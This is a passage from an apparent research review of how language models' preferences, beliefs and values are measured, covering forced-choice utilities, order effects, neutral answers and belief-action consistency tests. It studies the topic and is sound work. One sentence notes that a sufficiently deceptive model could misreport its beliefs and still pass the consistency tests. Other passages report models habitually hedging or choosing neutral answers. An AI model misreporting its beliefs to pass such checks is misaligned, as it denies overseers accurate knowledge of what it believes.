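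*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (Walha, Gruber and colleagues, 2025) refines the entropy itself by counting two answers as only partly different when their meanings are close. With GPT-4o writing the clarifications, this raised the detection score on AmbigQA from 63.5% to 69.2% when Microsoft's Phi-4 answered, but only from 59.5% to 60.4% when Llama 4 Maverick did. The refinement doesn't help when the only answers are "A" and "B", because there are no close meanings to account for.

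### A faithful paraphrase keeps the ambiguity

Researchers more often check the effect of wording by rephrasing the question. Mazeika and colleagues translated their prompts into six other languages, introduced typos and odd punctuation, varied the phrasing of the question, and replaced the labels A and B with pairs such as Red and Blue. They also placed the questions after long passages of code. The average utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini correlated strongly across all versions.

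As with the temperature checks, the correlations support the overall ranking but are weak evidence about any single pair. Suppose the utilities have a standard deviation of 1 across outcomes, and a rewording shifts each of them at random with a standard deviation of 0.25. The old and new utilities would still correlate at 0.97. But if the combined spread in the Thurstonian model is 1, a typical shift would move a pair's share from 60% down to 46% or up to 73%.

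Paraphrasing also doesn't remove the ambiguity. A good Korean translation of "A malaria programme receives $1 million" is as unclear as the English about whether the payment is yearly. If the model picked malaria 60% of the time in all seven languages, knowing the language would not help predict the answer, and all 0.97 bits of uncertainty would remain. Based on the clarifications in the running example, unclear wording would still account for 0.42 of those bits.

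Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, use paraphrases in this way. They put 1,367 moral scenarios to 28 models in six forms each, and separated inconsistency between the forms from the average entropy within a form. They take high entropy within a form to mean that the scenario is ambiguous to the model. This leaves ambiguity in the remaining entropy, whereas Hou and colleagues' method is meant to remove it from there. Scherrer and colleagues also use "ambiguity" to cover more than unclear wording. One of their "high-ambiguity" scenarios concerns a terminally ill mother who asks for help to end her life, where the wording is clear enough but it is hard to decide what to do.

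Changing a model's task seems to affect its choices more than rewording the question does. Trhlik and colleagues found a significant change in the model's choices in 10% of tests when they reworded their questions about countries, and in 37% when they changed the task, for example from a news article to a school essay. On average, rewording moved a country's rank about a third as far as changing the task did. A new task may suggest a different reading of the same words, while a faithful paraphrase is meant to preserve the original meaning.

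Models' answers to detailed questions can vary surprisingly little, even when the values are contested. For *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 medical dilemmas, each with a description of the patient's situation and wishes and two defensible recommendations. They asked 12 models about each case ten times at temperature 1.0. The median entropy was zero for 11 of the models. The 25 physicians who answered the same questions had a median entropy of 0.855 bits, equivalent to a 72–28 split.

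So a hard conflict of values need not make a model's choices split. But the models replied in free text, and the study had no vaguer versions of the cases, so it can't show how much of the consistency came from the detail. A direct test would be to cut each case to a single sentence and ask again. If the choices then split, restoring the details one at a time would show which omissions mattered, although some details would add facts about the patient rather than clarify the wording.

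## What do models answer when they may say "equal" or "it depends"?

Mazeika and colleagues argue that forced choice can reveal indifference even though the model cannot answer "equal", because a model without a preference gives the same letter whichever outcome comes first. When GPT-4o had to choose between receiving $3,000 and receiving a car, it answered "A" in both orders. It always took the money when the amount was $10,000, and always took the car when it was $1,000. Averaging over the two orders turns "always A" into a 50–50 split, which is how a random utility model represents indifference.

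To test this idea, the team fitted utilities to many models' answers with and without the averaging. With averaging, the utilities were much better at predicting choices left out of the fitting. The team concludes that order effects are "a learned mechanism for indicating neutrality".

The better fit does show that same-letter answers carry little information about a ranking. Without averaging, GPT-4o's "A" would count as a firm preference for either the money or the car, depending on which came first, and no set of utilities can predict labels that change with the order. But averaging would improve the fit just as much if GPT-4o gave the same letter because it lacked information about the car's value, because "a car" was too vague, or because it had conflicting reasons to choose each option.

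A fixed bias towards one letter could also produce these answers. Suppose the bias adds 4 to the score of whichever outcome is listed as A, and the temperature is 1. The table gives the share of answers that pick the better outcome.

| Score gap between the outcomes | No letter bias | Better outcome listed as A | Better outcome listed as B | Average of both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 98% | 2% | 50% |
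| 1 | 73% | 99% | 5% | 52% |
| 2 | 88% | 100% | 12% | 56% |
| 4 | 98% | 100% | 50% | 75% |

With a gap of 1, the model answers "A" almost every time, and the average looks like indifference even though the model favours one outcome. The car example can't rule this out, because its three sums of money are too far apart. If GPT-4o were exactly indifferent at $3,000, it should take the money at $3,100. If it still answered "A" in both orders at $4,000, either the bias would be hiding a preference or GPT-4o would have no ranking of the two.

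*DIAL* (2026), a paper on using language models as judges, estimates the order effect as a separate quantity alongside the items' scores. This is possible when pairs appear in both orders. In the row with a gap of 1, the log-odds of picking the better outcome are 5 in one order and −3 in the other, and their average equals the gap. However, this method needs fairly exact probabilities, and ten answers are too few to distinguish 99% from 100%.

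Other researchers see order effects as a defect. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) describes them as "positional heuristics" that undermine any estimate of what a model would trade for what. It found little or no order bias in GPT-4o, so the bias seems to depend on the task. Order effects can also be unstable. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) ran the same comparison twice on the same day, and GPT-3.5 picked the text listed first 11% of the time in one run and 49% in the other. That difference would be odd if picking by position were a settled way of expressing indifference, although GPT-3.5 is an old model.

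### A life or $30

In an online exchange about *Utility Engineering*, one reader objected that a person who found the question misguided would still have to pick an answer, which might be unrelated to what they would do in reality. The reply was that random utility models already account for this by treating arbitrary picks as indifference, but a pick can be arbitrary for reasons other than indifference.

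Another reader asked GPT-4o-mini to choose between $30 and saving one person from a terminal illness. It answered "B" 68% of the time when B was the money, and almost always when B was the life. Averaged over both orders, it chose the life 66% of the time, which looks like a mild preference for a human life over $30. The reader then reworded the options to make clear that the person would die if the model took the money, and GPT-4o-mini chose the life more than 99.9% of the time in either order. The order effect therefore seems to have come from an unclear question rather than indifference. The 68% is also uncertain, since the same prompt later gave about 90% for the life in some runs, and the *Utility Engineering* team saw more than 95%.

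Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, tested something close to a case where there is definitely no preference to express. They told models about a user who either seeks or avoids risk and has no preference between vivid and muted colours. The models then had to pick a phone case for the user, in vivid tangerine or muted pewter.

In five open-weight models, switching the user from risk-seeking to risk-averse moved such unrelated choices by more than 15 percentage points in 38% to 76% of test cases. When the description did state a preference, that share was at most 3.6%. The models could usually report correctly that the user had no preference, so they mostly understood the description. The shifts averaged 22 to 46 points in one direction, depending on the model, so the models can't have answered 50–50 for both users.

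This is evidence against the assumption that averaging over both orders turns indifference into an even split. The evidence concerns the preferences of a user described to the model, and the model may handle its own preferences differently. But it fits Graham and colleagues' suggestion that surface associations determine the choice when a model has no clear preference.

### Allowing two more answers

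*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) let 24 models say that they had no preference. It started from a forced-choice test in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which compares what models say they value with what they choose in concrete situations.

The test covers 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity. To measure stated preferences, the researchers ask a model which of two values should generally take priority. To measure revealed preferences, they have it choose between two actions in each of 3,000 dilemmas. Each choice counts as a win for the values behind the chosen action and a loss for those behind the other. Each set of answers gives a ranking of the 16 values, and the researchers compare the two rankings by their rank correlation, which is 1 if they match and around 0 if they are unrelated.

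Mahajan and colleagues added two possible answers, that the values or actions are equal and "It depends / cannot decide", with small variations in wording. When asked about stated preferences, models gave one of these neutral answers to between 48.2% and 100% of the questions. The models differed more in their revealed preferences. Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 mostly kept choosing an action, Gemma-3-4B answered "Equal" in about 70% of cases, and the Mistral-3-8B models gave neutral answers in nearly all cases.

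The added answers had a large effect on the correlation:

| Neutral answers allowed | Correlation between stated and revealed rankings |
|---|---|
| On neither side | Varies widely; about 0.2 for Llama-3.1-405B |
| On the stated side only | Higher in general; about 0.7 for Llama-3.1-405B |
| On both sides | Near zero or negative for many models |

Two unrelated rankings of 16 items often have a correlation of 0.2 by chance, but very rarely 0.7. So when Llama-3.1-405B does commit to a general priority, its forced choices in the dilemmas tend to agree with that priority. This supports using forced choice, because the forced answers must contain information about the model's priorities.

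Mahajan and colleagues attribute the rise to neutral answers filtering out weak preferences. Neutral answers may also filter out habits of picking a particular letter, which would affect the rankings in the same way. Unclear value names seem a less likely cause of the original mismatch. When Chiu and colleagues added a definition of each value to the forced questions, the correlation was still −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.28 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

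### What discarding the neutral answers does

Mahajan and colleagues leave neutral answers out of both rankings, arguing that keeping them would create too many ties for a proper ranking. But leaving them out can distort a ranking. Each value appears in 150 stated-preference questions. Suppose truthfulness wins 90, loses 10 and gets 50 neutral answers, while creativity wins 2, loses none and gets 148 neutral answers. Without the neutral answers, creativity ranks above truthfulness, with a win rate of 100% compared to 90%. If each neutral answer counted as half a win, truthfulness would score 77% and creativity 51%.

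Discarding neutral answers also leaves very little data for some models. A model is excluded only if more than 99% of its answers are neutral. One that is neutral in 98% of the dilemmas stays in, with about 60 choices to rank 16 values from. Its ranking will be mostly noise, so its correlation with any other ranking will be near zero. The collapse in the last row of the table therefore doesn't show that these models' stated values are unrelated to their choices.

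Mahajan and colleagues also gave each model its own stated ranking as an instruction, telling it always to follow the higher-ranked value. This brought the revealed ranking closer to the stated one in a few models but moved it further away in many, including all the Claude models. Perhaps models are bad at following a list of 16 priorities, or perhaps the list imposed an order on values that the model didn't really rank.

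The study also can't show what a 60% share means, because Mahajan and colleagues asked every question at temperature 0. A neutral rate of 70% means that a model gave neutral answers to 70% of the questions, not that it wavered on any of them. To find out what a 60% share means, a researcher would have to give the same model the same pairs in both formats and check whether the pairs that split under forced choice are the ones that get neutral answers.

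### Conflict and indifference in people

Research on people explains more precisely what a forced answer can hide. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, describe a person who has several priorities that can pull in different directions. Their model adds up the evidence for each option separately. If $s^+$ is the weighted evidence for the first option and $s^-$ the weighted evidence for the second, then

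$$r = s^+ + s^-, \qquad \kappa = s^+ - s^-$$

where r measures how much is at stake for the person's priorities and κ measures how far the evidence favours the first option. The person is indifferent if r is below some threshold. If r is above it but κ is small compared with r, the person is in conflict. Flanigan and Si's examples are a runaway trolley that will hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag, and one that will hit either your mother or 1,000 strangers.

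In the malaria example, suppose the evidence is 0.44 for malaria and 0.40 for school meals in one case, and 0.04 for malaria and 0 for school meals in another. The difference, κ, is 0.04 in both cases. A standard random utility model uses only κ, so with the noise level from Flanigan and Si's simulations it gives malaria a 60% share in both. But r is 0.84 in the first case and 0.04 in the second. With both thresholds at 0.25, the agent is in conflict in the first case and indifferent in the second.

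Flanigan and Si then simulated learning a person's priorities from forced answers. The simulated people settled their undecided cases by tossing a coin, following their most important priority, or favouring whichever candidate was more like themselves. The learning method treated all their answers as ordinary noisy preferences. Its estimates of how much each priority mattered were off by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. The resulting decisions lost at most 2.6% of the value at stake on average, but between 17% and 39% in the worst cases.

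Letting the simulated people report that they were undecided greatly reduced the error. With moderate thresholds, the error after 100 questions was 0.014 on a scale that runs up to 2, compared with 0.16 when people had to choose and their answers contained only well-behaved noise. When people could say they were undecided but the learner discarded those answers, the error was 0.34, which is worse than forcing a choice. Discarding these answers does harm because they come from the comparisons where the priorities are most evenly balanced, which are often the most informative.

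This result is a reason for caution about *Mind the Gap*, which discards answers in the same way. The higher correlation it reports shows that the remaining stated answers agree better with the forced choices, but not that they describe the model's priorities more accurately overall.

Separating conflict from indifference made almost no difference to how fast the learner improved, so a single "undecided" answer may be enough for estimating how much each priority matters. Interpreting an individual split still requires the distinction, because conflict and indifference call for different responses. A foundation could safely toss a coin between two programmes if its model were indifferent, but it would probably want to look at the choice again if the model's answer reflected conflict.

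### Is "it depends" only a habit?

Flanigan and Si's simulated people report their state honestly, apart from some noise. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real people might overuse an "undecided" answer to save effort. Language models may also answer "it depends" by default, because developers train chatbots to be balanced on contested questions. But that answer is reasonable for many of the stated-preference questions, which describe no situation and ask, for example, whether privacy should generally take priority over truthfulness.

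Questions with known answers are one way to check for this habit. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) gave models partial information about someone's preferences and asked whether that person preferred one item to another. The answer followed from the information in only some cases. Adding the option "there is not enough information to decide" helped Gemini 2.5 Pro notice when the answer didn't follow, but Claude 4.5 Sonnet also began to pick that option when the answer did follow.

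Ren and colleagues saw something similar when they added an indifference option to their questions about simulated users. With that option, the user's attitude to risk affected OLMo-2-32B's choices about risk only 13% to 29% as much as it normally did. The model presumably picked "indifferent" even for users with a stated preference.

But models don't always take a neutral answer when they can. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) asked models which of two patients should receive a kidney, and let them choose a coin flip instead. The models rarely chose the coin, though people often did. One reason may be that the models' choices were more consistent. When they had to pick a patient, only 0.2% to 6.2% of a model's answers went against its usual choice for that pair, compared with 17.3% for people. Of the models, Claude 3.5 Haiku went against its usual choice most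 often, and it also chose the coin most often.

The same study shows how easily training can change the rate of neutral answers. Dickerson and colleagues trained four small open-weight models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people, some of whom had chosen the coin. The models had never used the coin before training, but used it often afterwards. However, they had not learned when to use it. In more than 60% of the cases where they flipped the coin, the person had picked a patient, and they did not flip it in more than 75% of the cases where the person had. A neutral rate of 70% could therefore reflect a model's training more than its preferences.

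### A menu that separates the reasons

Even an honest "it depends" is hard to interpret, because it could mean that facts are missing, the wording is unclear or the model's values are uncertain. A better set of options would include a separate answer for each of these reasons.

*Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh and colleagues, 2020) lists reasons why people decline to choose: the options are too similar, neither is good enough, both are attractive, or each has advantages that the other lacks. Dickerson and colleagues turned some of these reasons into answers. Instead of the coin flip, they offered "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Neither patient deserves the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information". The models rarely picked any of these, although the wording made some difference for Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash. But each prompt contained only one of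 these answers, so a model that lacked information and was offered only "too similar" had to pick a patient or give a reason that didn't apply.

Other studies have changed the answer options for different purposes. The judging prompt in *From Weights to Words* (2026) allows "A", "B" or "negligible", and the researchers keep only judgments that stay the same when the order changes. This removes cases where the model picks the same letter in both orders, which Mazeika and colleagues count as ties. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) adds a compromise and a reframed alternative to each dilemma. Someone who picks the compromise likes it better than the first two options, but that doesn't explain why they were split between those two. Many studies still offer only two options, and Chawla and colleagues discard any answer that doesn't name one of them.

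No published study seems to have offered all the relevant reasons at once. For the malaria and school-meals example, the menu could contain the two programmes and these five answers, each with a follow-up to check it:

| Answer | What it would indicate | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| The two are equally good | Indifference | Add $1,000 to one grant; the model should now always pick it |
| It depends on a fact I don't have | Factual uncertainty | State the fact one way, then the other; the choice should change |
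| The question has more than one meaning | Ambiguity | State each meaning in turn; the choice should change |
| I know the facts but not which result matters more | Value uncertainty | Offer a ruling from the foundation for a slightly smaller grant; the model should accept |
| Neither is better, and they are not equal | Incomplete preference | Add $1,000 to one grant; the answer should stay the same |

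The follow-ups matter because a model may be unable to identify why it can't choose. *Utility Engineering*'s lead author said in the online exchange that models asked to explain a choice tend to justify it, even when they had been equally likely to choose the other option. This impression came from a few examples, but it is a reason to offer the menu before the model chooses.

The menu also needs control questions with a known right answer. A model should choose one option when asked whether a programme should receive $1 million or $2 million, with nothing else at stake. If both options are word for word the same, it should answer "equally good". If one grant is $1 million and the other is an unknown sum in a sealed envelope, it should answer that a fact is missing. To test ambiguity, a question could compare a fall of five percentage points in a poverty rate of 30% with a "10% fall", which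 could mean three points or ten. Researchers should also shuffle the order of the answers, since a longer menu doesn't stop models from favouring certain letters.

The controls would give a rough correction for habitual hedging. Suppose a model gives one of the "depends" answers to 30% of the control questions that have a clear answer, and to 50% of the real ones. If the habit is equally strong in both sets, it accounts for 30 of those 50 percentage points. The other 20 come from the 70% of real questions that the habit doesn't affect, so the model has a genuine reason to answer "it depends" to about 20/70 = 29% of the real questions. The accuracy of this estimate depends on how well the two sets match, so the controls should concern the same kinds of programmes and be about as long and as serious as the real questions.

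## Can beliefs and values be separated using choices already collected?

Researchers have already collected millions of forced choices from language models. If a better statistical analysis could extract beliefs and utilities from such data, researchers could tell an uncertain model from one with a weak preference without collecting new data.

Beliefs and utilities are hard to separate because choices depend on the two multiplied together. If a model gives the malaria money a 60% chance of being well spent and values that result at 10, the malaria programme has an expected utility of 6. The expected utility would be the same if the model gave it a 30% chance and valued the result at 20. Comparing the programme with more alternatives doesn't help, because the same product enters every comparison.

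This is true in general. Let $\mu(s)$ be an agent's belief that the world is in state s, and let $u_s(x)$ be the utility of getting x in that state. Take any other belief $\tilde\mu$ that gives every state some probability, and rescale the utilities to

$$\tilde u_s(x) = \frac{\mu(s)}{\tilde\mu(s)}\,u_s(x)$$

The product of belief and utility then stays the same in every state, so every option keeps its expected utility. An agent with either pair of beliefs and utilities would make the same choices, and noise of the same size would produce the same choice shares.

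Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, gives the example of a woman whose husband is paralysed and may recover within a year. An insurance policy costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he doesn't recover, and she is indifferent about buying it. If a dollar is worth the same to her either way, she must think he has a 90% chance of recovering. But she may value money more if he recovers and they can enjoy it together. If a dollar is worth three times as much to her in that case, her indifference means she gives him only a 75% chance.

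### How decision theorists obtain a unique belief

Leonard Savage, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), starts from bets with the same prize. An agent that would rather win $100 if it rains than if it snows must think rain more likely. Comparing rain with coin tosses puts a number on this belief. If the agent prefers betting on rain to betting on heads in one toss, but prefers betting on at least one head in two tosses to betting on rain, it thinks the probability of rain is between 50% and 75%. Comparisons with more tosses narrow the range. Once the beliefs are known, choices between gambles determine the utilities as usual.

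Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann found a shorter method in 1963, using devices with known odds such as roulette wheels. Suppose a model is indifferent between the school meals for certain and a spin that gives a 50% chance of a successful malaria programme and a 50% chance of no benefit. If no benefit is worth 0, the school meals are worth half as much as the successful programme. Suppose the model is also indifferent between winning a prize if the malaria money is well spent and having a 70% chance of winning the same prize on a wheel. It then assigns a probability of 0.7 to the money being well spent.

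Both methods assume that a prize has the same utility in every state, which isn't true for the woman in Tsakas's example. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed in *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990) that the problem remains even when an agent's choices fit this assumption perfectly. In their example, a dollar will be worth either 100 or 150 yen, and an agent that cares only about dollars thinks the two rates are equally likely. When the prize is in dollars, the agent is indifferent about which rate to bet on. But it prefers to bet on 100 when the prize is 100 yen, because that prize is worth a dollar at that rate and only 67 cents at the other.

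A researcher who assumed that a yen has the same utility at both rates would infer a 60% belief in the rate of 100, while one who assumed this of a dollar would infer 50%. Both descriptions fit every choice the agent makes, whether the prizes are in dollars or yen. The choices therefore determine a unique belief only once someone has decided which prizes have the same utility in every state. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) explains that choices can show that a description with constant utilities exists, but showing that this description is the true one requires other data.

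In a letter to Aumann that Tsakas quotes, Savage called the difficulty serious but wrote that he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

The same thing could happen with a language model. Suppose researchers let a model bet a $1,000 donation to a school on whether the malaria programme will succeed. Healthy children attend school more, so the model might value the donation 1.5 times as much if the programme succeeds. A model that gives success a 50% chance would then bet as if the chance were 60%.

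Most existing data lack the structure that these methods need. Savage's agent chooses between options that specify a prize for each state, whereas a model in the standard procedure chooses between sentences such as "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". Jeffrey's theory covers preferences between such sentences, but it allows an even wider range of beliefs to fit the same preferences. Suppose exactly one of two events will happen, and an agent thinks them equally likely and values them at 1 and −1. Its ranking would be the same if it gave the better event a 75% chance and valued the two events at 0.67 and −2, since the average is 0 in both cases.

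The conversion multiplies each probability by 1 + u/2, where u is the utility of the proposition, and divides each utility by the same factor. It preserves the ranking of any number of propositions, as long as the utilities average 0 overall and are all above −2. So even a complete, noiseless record of which sentences a model prefers would usually be compatible with a range of beliefs.

### Adding something the agent has no stake in

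Tsakas's own solution is to ask about a further fact, which he calls a proxy. Suppose the husband is in a drug trial, and his wife knows that he had a 50% chance of getting the drug instead of a placebo. Apart from its effect on his recovery, she doesn't care which he got. If he recovers, a dollar is therefore worth the same to her either way, so she has no reason to distort a bet on whether he got the drug, as long as the bet counts only if he recovers.

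Say these bets show that she would be 60% sure he got the drug if he recovered, and 20% sure if he didn't. If x is her overall belief that he will recover, the two cases must average to the known 50%:

$$0.6x + 0.2(1-x) = 0.5$$

This gives x = 0.75. The probability she assigns to him recovering on the placebo alone would then be 0.4 × 0.75 / 0.5 = 60%. We can calculate this without assuming that money is worth the same to her whether or not he recovers.

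For the malaria programme, the proxy could be whether the charity was in a randomly chosen half that received an extra accountant. The accountant would make good spending more likely but wouldn't matter in itself. The method would still assume that the model has no stake in the accountant, but this is easier to defend than the assumption that a donation is equally valuable in every state. It would also need new questions, because none of the choices already collected include such a proxy.

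The older remedies in Tsakas's survey also need more than ordinary choices. Some rely on what the agent would choose if it held particular beliefs. Others give it new information or let it influence which state occurs. All of them involve some change in the agent's beliefs.

### Good estimates of noise, poor estimates of beliefs

Even when there is a unique answer in principle, a realistic number of choices may not reveal it. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, tested this using simulated agents with known beliefs and utilities. Each option can lead to several consequences, with utilities ranging from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The agent chooses by the logit rule with scores of αη, where η is the option's expected utility and α is the agent's sensitivity. At α = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as α grows it picks the best option more reliably.

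Suppose there are three consequences, worth 0, 0.5 and 1. An option with a 40% chance of the middle consequence and a 40% chance of the best has an expected utility of 0.6. It would have the same expected utility if the middle consequence were worth 0.75 and the chance of the best were 30%. Separating the two explanations requires finding other options for which they predict different choices.

The sensitivity, α, was fairly easy to recover. In 50 simulations, its 90% intervals contained the true value 45 times. The intervals for beliefs and utilities were wide, and errors in one tended to go with errors in the other. Because of this trade-off, a researcher can accurately estimate how consistently an agent pursues expected utility without learning what it believes or wants.

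Helzner then added choices between lotteries with known odds, as Anscombe and Aumann's method suggests. The agent's beliefs don't affect these choices, so in principle they determine the utilities if the lotteries are varied enough. Using the same simulated agents, he compared 50 ordinary choices with a mix of 25 of each kind. Over 100 simulations, the mix narrowed the intervals for the utilities by about 0.8%, but didn't detectably change the size of the errors. It didn't detectably improve the estimates of α either, whereas going from 25 to 50 ordinary choices reduced their error by 27%.

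The 0.8% figure shows how weak a theoretical guarantee can be, but it depends heavily on how noisy the simulated agents were. Their median α was 1, so a typical agent would pick the best consequence over the worst only 73% of the time. Given a choice between the middle consequence for certain and an even chance of the best or the worst, such an agent would pick the certain option 50% of the time if it valued the middle consequence at 0.5, and 55% if it valued it at 0.7. Researchers would need nearly 800 answers to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference.

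An agent with α = 20 would move from 50% to 98%, a change that a few answers would be enough to reveal. When Helzner applied the method to real language models, his median estimates of α for Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranged from 53 to 85. Questions with known odds could therefore be much more useful for language models than these simulations suggest, especially if researchers choose the lotteries to be informative, which Helzner leaves for future work.

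Known odds don't solve the problem for beliefs. In the real applications, he described each of 30 insurance claims or gambles by 32 numbers computed from a text the model had written about it. Turning these numbers into beliefs takes 64 unknown weights when there are three consequences, and 96 when there are four. But choices among 30 items can reveal at most 29 independent differences in expected utility. Even an unlimited number of choices among the same items would leave the weights undetermined, so any estimate of them would depend partly on the analysis's assumptions.

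A fitted belief can also reflect an aversion to unknown odds. Some of the gambles involved urns with unknown proportions of coloured balls, which many people avoid even when the expected prize is the same. Helzner points out that his model could describe someone with this aversion as a consistent maximiser of expected utility who is pessimistic about the urns.

His demonstration used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, with 300 choices at each of five temperatures. As expected, GPT-4o's estimated sensitivity fell as the temperature rose, both for insurance claims and for gambles. The results for Claude were inconclusive. Both models are far behind current ones, so the estimates are useful mainly for showing that the method runs on real data.

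### Asking for the belief separately

If choices alone can't determine a model's beliefs, a researcher can ask the model to state them. But the probability a model states may have little to do with its choice. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin and colleagues derive two tests of whether the two are related, and neither requires knowing what the model values.

The sufficiency test checks whether the stated belief includes everything the model's decision reveals about the truth. If θ is the true diagnosis (1 for ill and 0 for healthy), p the stated probability of illness and a the action, the test requires

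$$P(\theta = 1 \mid p, a) = P(\theta = 1 \mid p)$$

Suppose a model states a 30% probability of illness for each of 100 patients, diagnoses 40 of them as ill and clears the other 60. If 18 of the 40 are ill (45%) but only 12 of the 60 are (20%), the model's decisions used information that its stated probabilities left out.

A model that stated random probabilities and acted at random would pass the sufficiency test, because its actions would reveal nothing. The monotonicity test rules this out by checking that choices move with the stated belief. For each action, let $d_a$ be its utility when the patient is ill minus its utility when the patient is healthy, and let $q_a(p)$ be its choice share at stated belief p. The sum

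$$\sum_a q_a(p)\, d_a$$

must never fall as p rises, and it must rise whenever the choice shares change.

Suppose $d_a$ is 1 for diagnosing illness, 0.5 for deferring the decision and 0 for clearing the patient. If the shares are 10%, 40% and 50% at a stated belief of 20%, the sum is 0.3. If they are 30%, 50% and 20% at a stated belief of 40%, the sum rises to 0.55, so the model passes. The test is lenient because the researchers don't know the real values of $d_a$ and accept any values that make the sum rise across five groups of cases, ordered by stated belief.

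Yamin and colleagues prove that such data can't support a stronger test than these two together. If a model passes both, its decisions exactly match those of some agent that holds the stated beliefs and approximately maximises expected utility. If it fails either, no such agent fits. But passing doesn't prove that the model holds those beliefs. A model that was good enough at deception could misreport its beliefs and still pass.

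They applied the tests to four medical tasks, with 200 cases in each and five repetitions per case. The models were GPT-5 with high reasoning, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the sufficiency test. To measure the size of the failures, the team trained a separate algorithm to predict the true diagnosis from the model's stated belief, and then from the belief and the action together. Adding the action reduced the average prediction error by 15% for Llama and by 5% to 6% for the other three.

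These are averages, and the reduction varied widely between tasks. For heart disease, it was 10% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 22% for DeepSeek-R1, but for fever it was below 2% for both models. A researcher who needs a model's beliefs about a particular subject should therefore test them on that subject.

The monotonicity results were better. In 9 of the 16 combinations, choices clearly moved in the right direction as the stated belief rose. Six more were compatible with this but less clear, and only Llama's decisions about fever violated the condition.

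The sufficiency test assumes that the value of an action depends only on whether the patient is ill. This assumption brings back the problem of state-dependent utility in another form. Suppose a model believes and reports that a young patient and an old patient each have a 30% chance of heart disease, when the true figures are 20% and 40%. If it puts more weight on avoiding missed diagnoses in old patients, it will diagnose them more often. Its decisions will then predict the disease better than its stated beliefs do, even though it has no further information about the risk. Yamin and colleagues accept that no observation can distinguish such a preference from a belief, and they choose to count it as belief.

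More recent work suggests that asking models for probabilities works better when the models are more capable. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) finds that weaker models change the probability at which they act when the same decision is reworded, while the strongest models mostly don't. Even for the weaker models, stated probabilities show which way beliefs move.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) measured models' beliefs from both their reports and their internal activity as they reasoned about moves in simple grid worlds. Changes in belief did not consistently explain changes in which move a model favoured. Some mistakes seemed to come from how a model turned information into action, rather than from missing information. A model's choices could be split for the same reason, in which case giving it more facts wouldn't help.

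### Working out the costs behind a diagnosis

Once researchers have a model's stated beliefs, they can estimate what it values. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* for the same four models and four tasks, which concern structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants. They again asked for the probability and the decision separately. The model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

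They describe a model's values by three costs: $c_{FP}$ for a false positive (diagnosing a healthy patient), $c_{FN}$ for a false negative (clearing an ill one) and $c_D$ for deferring. At a stated probability p, the expected costs are

$$\text{diagnose: } (1-p)\,c_{FP} \qquad \text{clear: } p\,c_{FN} \qquad \text{defer: } c_D$$

If the costs are 1, 4 and 0.5, clearing has the lowest expected cost when p is below 12.5%, diagnosing when p is above 50%, and deferring in between. The team assumed that choices follow the logit rule, with expected cost in place of negative utility, and searched for the costs that made the observed decisions most likely. As with utilities fitted to choice shares, the absolute size of the costs has no meaning, so the team reports only their ratios.

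The estimates depend directly on the stated beliefs. Suppose a model cannot defer and diagnoses whenever its stated probability is above 20%. The expected losses from diagnosing and not diagnosing must be equal at 20%, so the model treats a false negative as four times as bad as a false positive. But if the probability behind its decisions is always twice the one it states, it switches at 40%, and the correct ratio is 1.5.

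If the stated beliefs are right, a researcher can learn more from a 60% share by combining it with those beliefs than from choices alone. A model with costs of 1 and 4 diagnoses 60% of patients when p is 28%. A model with costs of 10 and 40, and the same noise, diagnoses 60% when p is 21%. The researcher can't tell from one such share which kind of model produced it, but can from shares at several levels of belief. At p = 50%, the model with low costs diagnoses 82% of patients and the other diagnoses practically all of them. Even then, the researcher can learn the costs only relative to the noise.

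Yamin and colleagues measured consistency as the percentage of decisions that had the lowest expected cost, given the model's stated belief and its fitted costs. They refitted the costs for each kind of prompt. They also repeated the calculation with costs that the models reported.

| Source of the costs | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | GPT-5, high reasoning | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
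| Fitted, ordinary prompt | 82.2% | 74.6% | 73.1% | 61.3% |
| Fitted, prompt includes the model's own probability | 86.9% | 100.0% | 94.5% | 85.0% |
| Fitted, prompt includes the true probability | 89.8% | 99.2% | 98.8% | 90.6% |
| Fitted, prompt includes costs to apply | 77.4% | 77.3% | 73.7% | 76.7% |
| Reported by the model for the task in general | 24.2% | 58.0% | 41.2% | 54.8% |
| Reported by the model for the individual case | 28.0% | 57.9% | 32.4% | 60.4% |

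(When the prompt includes the true probability, the calculation uses that in place of the stated belief.)

With the ordinary prompt, a single set of costs for each task accounts for 61% to 82% of decisions. This is reasonable evidence that the models trade off errors in a regular way, but a high percentage can also be trivial, because a deferral cost of zero would account for every decision of a model that always deferred, whatever it believed. Yamin and colleagues report that some models almost always deferred under the ordinary prompt.

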